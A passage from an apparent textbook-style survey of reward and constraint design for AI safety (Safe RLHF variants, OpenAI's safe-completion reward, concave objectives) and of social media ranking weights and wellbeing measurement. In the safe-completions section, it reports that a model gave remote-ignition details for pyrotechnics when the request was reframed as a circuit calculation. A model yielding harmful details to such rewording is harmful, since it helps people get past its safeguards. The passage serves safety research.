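Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) improved on these results in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* with PbCRL, a method that changes how the cost model learns. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the Safe RLHF data and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare its answers with those of the model before this training. PbCRL won 82.1% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 80.7% on helpfulness, while Safe RLHF won 76.5% and 79.4%.

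Li, Ruan and Geng trained a third model on the helpfulness reward alone, and it still won 60.7% of the comparisons on harmlessness. They conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to rise together in chatbots, unlike speed and collision avoidance in robots. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset with the same two kinds of label, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safe label. The two findings can both be true, because *BeaverTails* examined which answers in a collection were safe, while the 2026 experiment examined what happened when a very small model got better at answering. A judge may well rate a coherent answer above a muddled one for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

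The gap between 60.7% and 76.5% also doesn't cleanly measure what the limit added, because the reward-only run must have stopped well short of the best it could do. Adding a limit can't raise the highest reward a policy can reach, yet the model trained on reward alone averaged a reward of 2.78, against 4.05 for Safe RLHF.

These methods require more training whenever the limit changes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

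### When the multiplier keeps moving

In the three-policy table, A had a task score of 90 and harm of 40, B had 76 and 22, and C had 70 and 10. With a harm limit of 25, a developer choosing from the list by hand would take B. Training with a Lagrange multiplier won't select B, because the objective at each step is still a weighted sum, and B doesn't have the highest sum at any weight.

Suppose λ starts at 0.5. A has the highest total, but its harm is above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 2/3, C has the highest total and its harm is below the limit, so λ falls again. Training alternates between A and C, with an average harm of 25 over the whole run. But the developer releases only one model, and whether it resembles A or C depends on when training stopped.

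Real training, which moves in small steps, can circle too. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out that the standard guarantee for these alternating updates covers only the average of all the models produced during training. They illustrate the problem with a simple game in which one variable is adjusted to raise the product of the two and the other to lower it, with the solution at zero for both. When each variable is a single number, plain updates with a step size of 0.1 multiply the distance from the solution by about 1.005 each time, so the pair spirals outwards and the distance doubles after roughly 140 steps.

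Their remedy is to predict where the policy and the multiplier are heading and base each update on that prediction. They prove, for an idealised setting where training can set the probability of every answer freely, that the last model approaches the best one. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets close, and the remaining gap depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

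*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the constrained problem but proposes a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier. One textbook form of fixed penalty charges only for harm above the limit:

T − μ · max(0, H − 25)

With μ = 1, A scores 75, B scores 76 and C scores 70, so this formula does select B. Any μ above 14/15 gives the same result. The developer still has to choose μ, but doesn't have to set it as precisely as λ.

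### How an average limit can hide concentrated harm

Under the constraint, the developer can score better than B by serving A to half of the users and C to the other half. The average harm is (40 + 10)/2 = 25, which just meets the limit, and the average task score is 80, four points above B's. But half of the users experience harm of 40, nearly twice what anyone would experience under B.

A single model can produce the same pattern if it behaves like A with some kinds of users and like C with others. The users who are harmed more need not be a random half. If a chatbot caused harm of 5 to every user, and the harm to 1% of them then rose to 100 because they became dependent on it, the average would rise only to 5.95.

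When costs can go below zero, very safe answers can more easily offset dangerous ones in the average. With a threshold of −3, a chatbot could meet the limit even if a quarter of its answers had a cost of +9, which is clearly unsafe, as long as the rest had a cost of −7. This didn't happen on Dai and colleagues' test prompts, where harmful answers became rare, but their limit didn't rule it out. They had first wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but settled for the average because a guarantee for every possible answer is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

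A second weakness of an average limit is that the developer sees only an estimate of the average. A model may seem to meet the limit because the test happened to contain easy prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. An algorithm of this type must keep the probability of returning an unsafe model below a number δ that the developer chooses. If it can't, it returns "No Solution Found".

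The method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside for a final test and trains on the others. During training it uses a deliberately pessimistic limit, requiring the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the threshold. This makes the model more likely to pass the test. The test itself computes an upper bound on the average cost:

sample average + t · (standard deviation / √m)

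where m is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For δ = 0.1 and a large sample, t is about 1.28. Suppose the threshold is 0, the sample average is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 4. With 1,000 answers the bound is −0.04, so the model passes. With 100 answers it is about +0.32, and the algorithm returns no model, although the sample average is the same.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with δ = 0.1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, 30 successes in a row would still happen about 4% of the time, so the experiment only just supports the promised rate. They also tested five thresholds, tightening from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12, but they trained each method only once per threshold. The extra caution didn't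 seem to make the model less helpful. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30.

The guarantee covers the average cost as scored by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test, so it no longer holds if the cost model is wrong or users start asking different things. It also does little to prevent concentrated harm. Training penalises uneven costs through the standard deviation, but this penalty is meant to allow for uncertainty in the estimate, so it shrinks as the sample size grows. With enough data, a half-and-half mix of A and C would pass a limit of 26.

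*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), from the same laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, limits the whole distribution of costs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims for first-order stochastic dominance over a reference policy, which means that the new policy must not exceed any given level of cost more often than the reference policy does. This can be checked by sorting each policy's costs from worst to best and comparing the worst with the worst, the second worst with the second worst, and so on. If the reference policy gave every user harm of 25, B would pass, but the mix of A and C would fail because half of its users are above that level.

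RAD can also weight some parts of the sorted list more heavily than others. A developer who cares most about the worst-off half might give it three quarters of the weight. The mix then scores 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5, and B still scores 22. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* reports from its experiments that RAD can be more harmless than methods that limit the average, with competitive helpfulness, and that several variants performed better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

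A policy that greatly reduced harm for 99% of users but slightly increased it for the worst-off 1% would fail the dominance requirement. But a policy that badly harms a tenth of its users could still meet the requirement if the reference policy already does the same. How well the requirement protects users therefore depends on the choice of reference policy.

### When the cost model underestimates rare, severe harm

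A limit on the whole distribution still relies on the cost model to assign high costs to severe harm. A cost model trained on comparisons can rank answers well, but a limit depends on the size of the costs. If most outcomes cost 5 and a few cost 200, the model can rank them all correctly while giving the worst ones a score of 15. The predicted average can then fall within the limit when the true average exceeds it.

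Li, Ruan and Geng found this in simulated robots, where the true costs were known. Severe accidents there tend to follow one another, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit the next. They compared a standard cost model with their own on three navigation tasks:

| Task | Limit on true cost | True cost with standard cost model | True cost with PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
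| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

On the Goal task, the standard cost model estimated an average cost of 0.12, very close to its own limit of 0, but the true cost was 35% above the true limit. Accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. On the Button task, the standard model classified safe and unsafe runs slightly more accurately than PbCRL's (82% against 80%), but the robot trained on it far exceeded the limit.

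The standard method trains the cost model to score unsafe runs above 0. PbCRL raises that minimum, which stretches the upper end of the scale. A minimum of 1 worked best in tests. At 0.1 the robot still broke the limit, and at 2 it became too cautious. During training, the program adjusts the minimum until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share in the labels.

The adjustment works because a person, or in these experiments a program with access to the true costs, can label a run as unsafe soon after it happens. If a chatbot's harm took half a year to appear, there would be no timely labels to compare the predictions with. The method also corrects only for harm that the labels cover, and Dai and colleagues' 14 categories don't include dependence on a chatbot.

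### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a different rule in GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made the wording of a request too important. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when a user presented the remote ignition of a pyrotechnic charge as a circuit calculation, but refused to give the same information when the request began "Tell me how to light".

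Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of guessing at the intention. For each prompt related to safety, one reward model gives a safety score between 0 and 1, with 0 for severe violations of OpenAI's content policy and values in between for minor or borderline ones. Another gives a helpfulness score between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose answer X scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer Y scores 0.5 and 0.6. An equal-weight average gives X 0.60 and Y 0.55, which ranks the less safe answer higher. Multiplying the two scores gives X 0.20 and Y 0.30, which ranks Y higher.

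The difference arises because, with a product, the value of safety relative to helpfulness depends on the current scores. A small gain in safety is worth helpfulness divided by safety times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. For X that ratio is 5, so improving safety by 0.01 is worth as much as improving helpfulness by 0.05. For Y it is about 0.83. The lower the safety score is relative to helpfulness, the more an improvement in safety counts, without anyone setting a weight.

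A product also discourages over-refusal. A bare refusal with a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0 gets 0 from the product, whereas the equal-weight average gives it 0.5, nearly as much as Y. But some requests have no safe direct answer, so Yuan and colleagues also count indirect help towards the helpfulness score. They define indirect help as how well the answer supports the user's "underlying well-being and goals", through constructive alternatives or a well-explained refusal. When asked the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

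This objective therefore includes wellbeing as something to increase. However, both reward models take only the prompt and the final answer as input, so they would not detect harm that builds up over many conversations, such as a growing need for nightly reassurance.

Yuan and colleagues tested the training by comparing two pairs of models. The first pair, used in a controlled experiment, had the same design and data and differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, four times per prompt, and another model graded the answers.

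In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4 for malicious prompts, and by less for the other two types. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

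People reached similar verdicts on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement and not OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also milder than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

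These results favour the whole training package over refusal training, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. The controlled models differed in the example answers they imitated as well as in the reward, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test a weighted sum of the same two scores. The largest gain also depends on the grading scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model trained to offer alternatives will score higher almost by definition. The human comparisons are more convincing here because reviewers simply chose the more helpful answer.

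The product can't fall below zero, so an answer with a safety of 0 gets the same reward as a useless one, however bad the consequences. Suppose a full answer is perfectly safe 90% of the time and a severe violation the other 10%, while a partial answer is always safe but has a helpfulness of 0.8. The product favours the full answer, because it averages 0.9 and the partial one 0.8. A weighted sum with a large enough penalty would favour the partial answer.

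The result also depends on where the safety scale starts. Multiplying every safety score by ten leaves the ranking under a product unchanged, though it would change the balance between the terms of a weighted sum. But adding 0.3 to every safety score would give X 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 and Y 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, reversing the preference. The decision to score a borderline answer 0.2 instead of 0.5 therefore has much of the influence that λ had in the weighted sum.

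### Making each further improvement count for less

Multiplying helpfulness by safety ranks answers in the same order as adding the logarithms of the two scores, provided all scores are above zero, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The logarithm is a concave function, which means it flattens as it rises. Raising safety from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to its logarithm as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. A designer can use other concave functions to choose how quickly improvements lose their value.

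Economists often require a utility curve to satisfy the Inada conditions, meaning that it is infinitely steep as the quantity approaches zero and almost flat when the quantity is very large. Inada-style transformations apply such a curve to each reward before adding them up. The square root, for example, gives X a total of 1 + 0.447 = 1.447 and Y a total of 0.707 + 0.775 = 1.482, so Y wins, as it did with the product. A chatbot trained this way gains much more reward by fixing an answer whose safety is close to zero than by making a very helpful answer slightly more helpful.

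Soft maximin starts from a stricter principle. Plain maximin judges each answer by its lowest score, which is 0.2 for X and 0.5 for Y. It ignores every other score, so once safety is the lower of the two, extra helpfulness is worth nothing. The soft version lets all the scores count but emphasises the low ones. One way to do this is to maximise

−(e^(−k · helpfulness) + e^(−k · safety))

where k controls the emphasis. When k is close to zero, the formula ranks answers almost as a plain sum would, and when k is very large it behaves like maximin. For X and Y the preference changes at a k of about 0.64. A designer who has replaced λ with k still has to decide whether it should be 0.5 or 1, and those two values select different answers.

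Concave scores can reach policies that no fixed weight selects. Suppose the objective subtracts the square of harm:

T − c · H²

This is effectively a concave score, because each further reduction in harm counts for less. With c = 0.014, one extra unit of harm reduces the total by about 0.28 when harm is 10 and by about 1.12 when it is 40. B then has the highest score at 69.2, compared with 68.6 for C and 67.6 for A.

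The order in which the program squares and averages harm can change which option wins. If it squares each user's harm and then averages, the half-and-half mix of A and C scores 68.1 and loses to B. If it averages first and then squares, the mix scores 71.3 and wins. Only the first method penalises the mix for leaving half of the users much worse off than the rest.

A concave curve also magnifies errors where it is steep. The logarithms of safety scores of 0.02 and 0.04 differ by as much as those of helpfulness scores of 0.4 and 0.8. If the safety model's typical error is 0.02, the difference between the two safety scores may be entirely noise. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons also have no natural zero, so adding 5 to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged but moves the scores to a flatter part of the curve.

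These rules select different policies from the same three, and each rule's selection changes with its setting. The table assumes that all users of a given policy experience the same harm and that the developer may assign different users to different policies.

| Rule | First setting | Selected | Second setting | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average harm | 25 | Half A, half C | 20 | One third A, two thirds C |
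| Limit on each user's harm | 25 | B | 20 | C |
| Task score × safety | Safety reaches 0 at harm 100 | C | Safety reaches 0 at harm 200 | A |
| Task score − c · harm², for each user | c = 0.014 | B | c = 0.01 | A |

With any of these rules, the developer still has to decide how much harm to accept for a gain in performance. Instead of setting λ, the developer sets the threshold for a limit, the zero point of the scale for a product, or the steepness of the curve for a concave score. For a limit on average harm, the developer can even calculate the equivalent weight. Near a limit of 25, allowing one more unit of average harm would raise the best available task score by two thirds of a point, so the developer who chose 25 has in effect chosen λ = 2/3.

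A threshold is easier to discuss than a weight when it has meaningful units, such as injuries per million journeys. Safe RLHF set its threshold at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, on a scale the cost model learned from crowdworkers' comparisons. Zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers on that scale, but −3 doesn't correspond to any amount of harm that a user could recognise.

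## How social media platforms choose ranking weights

Social media feeds rank posts by a weighted sum. Leaks and a few deliberate disclosures have made some of the weights public, and Facebook's are the best documented. Its staff chose the weights, heard from publishers about the effects, and later cut several.

### The formula behind a feed

Most people have more posts waiting for them than they can read in one sitting, so Meta ranks the posts separately for each of Facebook's more than 2 billion users. Each post's score adds up the user's predicted reactions, with a weight on each. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote the formula from a leaked TikTok document:

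P(like) · w_like + P(comment) · w_comment + E[playtime] · w_playtime + P(play) · w_play

P stands for a predicted probability and E for an expected amount. The weights apply after the models make their predictions, so an employee can change which content ranks higher without retraining the models.

Suppose a platform gives a like 1 point, a comment 5 and a share 10. It has two posts to rank for a user: a neighbour's photograph of a dog and an angry rumour about a local school.

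| | Dog photograph | School rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of a share | 1% | 4% |
| Score from engagement | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the user would call it harmful | 1% | 25% |
| Total with a weight of −2 on harm | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Total with a weight of −3 on harm | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rumour ranks first by a wide margin on engagement alone. A weight of −2 on predicted harm narrows the gap, and anything stronger than about −2.3 reverses the order. But the order also depends on the harm prediction. If the model predicted a 15% chance of harm from the rumour instead of 25%, the rumour would score 0.50 at a weight of −3 and rank first again.

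Errors of that size are likely. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. One platform reported that its predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Real formulas also often have hundreds more terms and adjustments than this one.

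### Facebook's points for comments, shares and anger

In 2018, Facebook began prioritising "meaningful social interactions" and needed a way to count them. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents in 2021, and The Wall Street Journal reported the points system they described. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30.

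When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave them all five times the weight of a like, so an angry face counted that much whatever the user was angry about. Internal research later found that the weight on anger had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content, according to Milli and colleagues, who cite The Washington Post's reporting on leaked documents.

Publishers noticed the 2018 change too. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that it was helping divisive posts spread and so encouraging people to make them. According to one leaked document, some political parties in the European Union felt the new algorithm had forced them to "skew negative" and led them into more extreme policies. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that many publishers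 complained that the company's incentives led them to put out things they weren't proud of. Publishers and parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for what they chose to post, but their complaints agree that the ranking encouraged them to post different things.

A Facebook spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. That may well be true, but the claim in the documents was only about how the weights affected posts on Facebook.

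Facebook ran experiments comparing people who had the new ranking with a holdout group that kept the old one, and found little effect on users. According to leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people, using a six-month holdout group, found no difference in general wellbeing.

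Such a comparison could easily have missed the effect that publishers described, because both groups saw posts from the same pool. If publishers had written angrier posts to suit the new weights, the holdout group would have seen some of them too.

Facebook later cut several weights. The Washington Post reported that Facebook set the weight on the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, after which its data scientists saw less misinformation and no loss of activity. In 2021 the company removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for posts about politics. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health posts differently.

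### Demoting posts that users call bad for the world

Facebook also tried penalising harm directly. In 2020 it asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and planned to use the answers to train models that would demote posts. An internal analysis found that "bad" answers were more common than average for posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%. Former employees have claimed that the company chose this question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

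In November 2020 The New York Times, citing an internal summary, reported what happened when Facebook trained a model to predict the "bad" answers and used it in ranking. The first version strongly demoted the posts the model flagged. Users saw less of the objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. A second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the objectionable material in feeds, but visits did not fall, and Facebook adopted it.

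Facebook had in effect weakened the harm penalty until it no longer reduced visits. On this account, Facebook limited lost visits to about zero and accepted whatever reduction in harm that allowed, whereas Safe RLHF set its limit on harm.

### Deriving weights from the properties of a signal

Milli and colleagues asked which weights a platform should choose if it wants people to see the posts they would value on reflection. They judged each behaviour, such as a click or a like, by three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to do it for a post they value more than for one they value less. Likes are more value-faithful than clicks, because people click on plenty of things they don't value. Noisiness is the variance of the platform's predictions of the behaviour, which tends to be higher when there is less data. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for people who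 make posts to produce the behaviour artificially. Clicks are not very strategy-robust, since a misleading headline can attract them.

Their model has one user and two producers, one of whom has the better post. Write VF for a behaviour's value-faithfulness, σ² for the variance of its prediction and w for its weight. The better post leads by Σ w·VF on average, while the typical error in that lead is proportional to √(Σ w²σ²). The chance that the better post comes first is therefore highest when the weights maximise

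Σ w·VF / √(Σ w²σ²)

The best choice is to make each weight proportional to VF/σ².

Suppose comments have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09, while clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. Dividing value-faithfulness by variance gives about 6.7 for comments and 20 for clicks, so a click should get three times the weight of a comment, even though comments are three times as faithful. These weights rank the better post first 97.7% of the time, compared with 94.1% for weights proportional to value-faithfulness alone and 92.1% for ranking on comments alone.

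Survey answers about harm may be the most faithful signal a platform has, but also the hardest to predict. The formula would then give them little weight, which would weaken a harm penalty based on them. Similarly, Rolf and colleagues found in a simulation that putting too much weight on a noisy welfare score reduced actual welfare.

In the model, strategy-robustness does not affect which weights are best for the user. Both producers put the same effort into manipulation, so their efforts cancel and the order of the posts stays the same. The producers would still prefer weights on behaviours that are hard to manipulate, because they would waste less effort. However, the model treats the value of each post as fixed, so it does not cover the harm that publishers complained about to Facebook, which was a change in the posts themselves.

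Milli and colleagues then applied the formula to data that Facebook had released to researchers. The data covered about 70 million links, each shared publicly at least 100 times between 2017 and 2022, with counts of likes, loves, hahas, wows, sorrys and angers. They used the links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month. They estimated weights from one month's links and used them to rank the next month's. To measure value, they assumed that a "love" reaction was worth one unit and that any other reaction was worth its correlation with "love".

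The researchers compared three sets of weights. Their formula put the most weight on "love" and "wow", while weights based on value-faithfulness alone put the most on "love" and "like". Facebook's weights at the time gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The formula delivered more user value than either alternative. The links it ranked highest also included less content that fact-checkers had rated false, and they came from websites that experts rated more highly.

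The formula had an advantage over Facebook's weights in the test of user value, because the test and the formula used the same "love"-based definition of value. But the weights based on value-faithfulness alone had the same advantage and still did worse than the formula, so allowing for noise helped. The result on misinformation is more persuasive, because the formula included nothing specific to misinformation.

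Using "love" as the standard is questionable, because people can love a false story that flatters their side. The correlations also use counts, which could raise the value assigned even to anger, because a widely seen link tends to collect more of every reaction. Facebook's real formula used many signals besides these six reactions. Milli and colleagues re-ranked past data without showing the new order to anyone, so the experiment can't show how users or publishers would have responded.

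### Surveys, quality scores and the effect on visits

Platforms rank by predicted engagement because doing so brings people back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Facebook's chronological feed also showed 70% more material from untrustworthy sources, because the usual ranking penalised low quality as well as rewarding engagement.

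A quality score rates a post regardless of who sees it. It might come from paid raters or from a model that recognises clickbait or spam. Facebook tested the effect of these scores by removing many of them from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, it likewise lost watch time at first and benefited only later.

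A penalty can therefore reduce usage in a short test and still be good for business. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to convince people that a change that hurts their current numbers will help them in two years. The visits Facebook lost by strongly demoting "bad for the world" posts might also have recovered, though nobody outside the company can check.

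Platforms use surveys to ask users about things that clicks leave unclear, such as whether they valued a post. Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used survey questions about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

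A newer study from Meta offers some short-term evidence. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, a paper from 2026, asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. They collected 63,708 answers across 18 countries and trained a model to predict the probability, p, of a positive answer. The ranking then changed a video's score in one of two ways:

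if p is above 0.76, add α

if p is below 0.38, subtract β · (0.38 − p)

α and β are weights that the company tunes. Videos in between keep their old score. The demotion grows as p falls, so a video with p = 0.18 loses four times as much as one with p = 0.33.

In a 14-day test, the penalty reduced reported content by about 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, while sessions per user rose by 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues do not claim to have shown any longer-run value to users. The penalty applies to videos that people don't expect to come back for, rather than to videos that harm them. The woman who asks a chatbot every night about her friends would probably say she was very likely to return. Bakhshi and colleagues also found that "worth your time" answers did not improve predictions of who would return the next day. A company that chooses its survey questions by how well they predict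 returns will end up with a question that measures something close to engagement.

Platforms also get information from explicit controls, such as a button for seeing less of something, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users use them. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on their posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. A small X on each post gets more use than most settings. When Facebook used signals like this in ranking, "worth your time" survey scores rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Platforms have to be somewhat wary of these signals, because people also report or block posts to hurt opponents.

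### Who sets the weights and who bears the error

Product and engineering staff usually choose the weights, using live experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. Even a company that cared only about retention would struggle to find the best weights. That would take many large, long experiments, so the company could test only a few of the possible combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but differences between users bias them.

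LinkedIn has published an unusually clear account of the process, for phone notifications rather than a feed. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to decide whether to send each notification, with this reward:

w_s · (visits) + w_c · (predicted clicks) − w_v · (1 if sent, 0 if not)

The last term penalises the volume of notifications. The first set of weights can come from past experiments and from analyses linking each measure to the company's long-term goals. The team then trains policies with different weights, compares them on stored data and tests the best ones on users. The version LinkedIn adopted sent 1.73% fewer notifications than the old system, while visits rose by 0.24% and weekly users by 0.18%. The weights represent what a visit, a click or a notification is worth to LinkedIn,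 and the objective accounts for the user's interests only through behaviour that LinkedIn already counts.

A company may never detect the harm caused by a badly chosen weight. Large ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 of a standard deviation over six weeks, which only a very large survey can detect. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless to most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

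Some of the harm affects people who don't use the platform. If the European parties were right about why they took more extreme positions, the consequences also affected people who had never opened Facebook. No experiment that compares two groups of Facebook users would measure the harm to those people.

### Publishing the weights, or handing them to users

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025 by a group of researchers and former platform staff convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes rules for platforms. Platforms would have to publish the data and weights in their recommender systems, how they measure long-term value to users, and the measures they use to judge their product teams. They would also have to keep holdout groups for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and submit them to an independent audit. Outside the United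 States, they would also have to measure and publish harms to groups at particular risk.

Ranking weights are hard to interpret without the predictions they multiply. Twitter published its exact weights on ten behaviours in 2023, but a weight of 10 on something that happens once in a thousand views adds less to a typical score than a weight of 1 on something that happens once in five. Disclosing how companies judge their teams could be more useful than disclosing weights, since in the "bad for the world" case the company seems to have chosen the weight because it was unwilling to lose visits. Keeping some users on the old weights for a year would help measure slow effects, but Facebook's quality scores took up to two years to show a benefit, and those users would still see posts written to suit the new weights.

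Another approach is to let users influence the ranking. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment of this kind by researchers from several universities, including Toronto, Berkeley and MIT, working with Meta. Volunteers' Facebook feeds respond to their feedback over several months, long enough to look for effects that a two-week test would miss. The article was written while the experiment was under way and had no results to report.

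In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set the weights themselves. The weights apply to 19 values from a psychological theory, including caring, achievement and tradition. A language model, GPT-4o, rates from 0 to 6 how strongly a post expresses each value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. If a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and the rest to 0, a post rated 6 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 6 − 1 = 5.

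In the first experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own Twitter feed, one in the usual order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set their own weights, and they recognised the resulting feeds less reliably as the combinations of values became more complicated. The new rankings had almost no relation to Twitter's order, although Twitter had already selected every post.

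These experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed they had asked for, not whether it was good for them. The value closest to preventing harm, which the researchers defined as "avoiding upsetting or harming other people", was the only one that participants recognised less than half the time. The rating scale also limits what a user can penalise, because a post that contradicts a value scores 0 on that value, the same as an unrelated post. Someone who gives tolerance the highest weight can raise tolerant posts but can't use that weight to put a hateful post below one about the weather.

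## Measuring wellbeing well enough to train on it

To train a feed or a chatbot for wellbeing, a developer has to choose among rival accounts of wellbeing and then needs a measurement that responds to what the system did.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

The online textbook AI Safety, Ethics, and Society gives three common interpretations of wellbeing: the balance of pleasure over pain, the satisfaction of a person's preferences, and a collection of objective goods. These goods might include happiness, health, relationships and knowledge, and they count towards a good life whatever the person believes or wants. Philosophers who favour the third view argue that pleasure isn't the only thing of value and that some preferences are mistaken or harmful.

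Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister and asks a chatbot for a polite excuse to skip her birthday dinner. The chatbot writes a convincing one. He had been dreading the dinner and spends a pleasant evening at home, so a score based on feeling goes up. A score based on a list of goods that includes relationships goes down, even if he never misses her. A score based on preferences depends on which preference counts, because he wanted the excuse but has also wanted for years to stay on good terms with her.

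The feeling account also extends beyond that evening. If the rift makes him unhappy ten years later, that unhappiness belongs in the total. Choosing an account therefore doesn't settle how long to keep measuring.

Researchers can agree on a finding and still disagree about what it means for wellbeing. In the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, but started the next day as lonely as before. He thinks this is worth celebrating, since the relief can recur every day and the loneliest people benefit most. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks the same pattern suggests that the technology is addictive. De Freitas has the better case if wellbeing is a sum of pleasant hours, but Epstein has reason to worry if it includes human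 company as a good in its own right. More data on next-day loneliness wouldn't settle their disagreement.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, decline to choose an account of wellbeing. They define it as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, beyond any improvement in mood. They point out that a woman in labour and an athlete in training are in pain but may still be doing well. This definition rules out training a chatbot on the user's mood after each reply. It doesn't settle the birthday dinner example if, a year later, the man is content but still not speaking to his sister.

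### Two questionnaires and what they can detect

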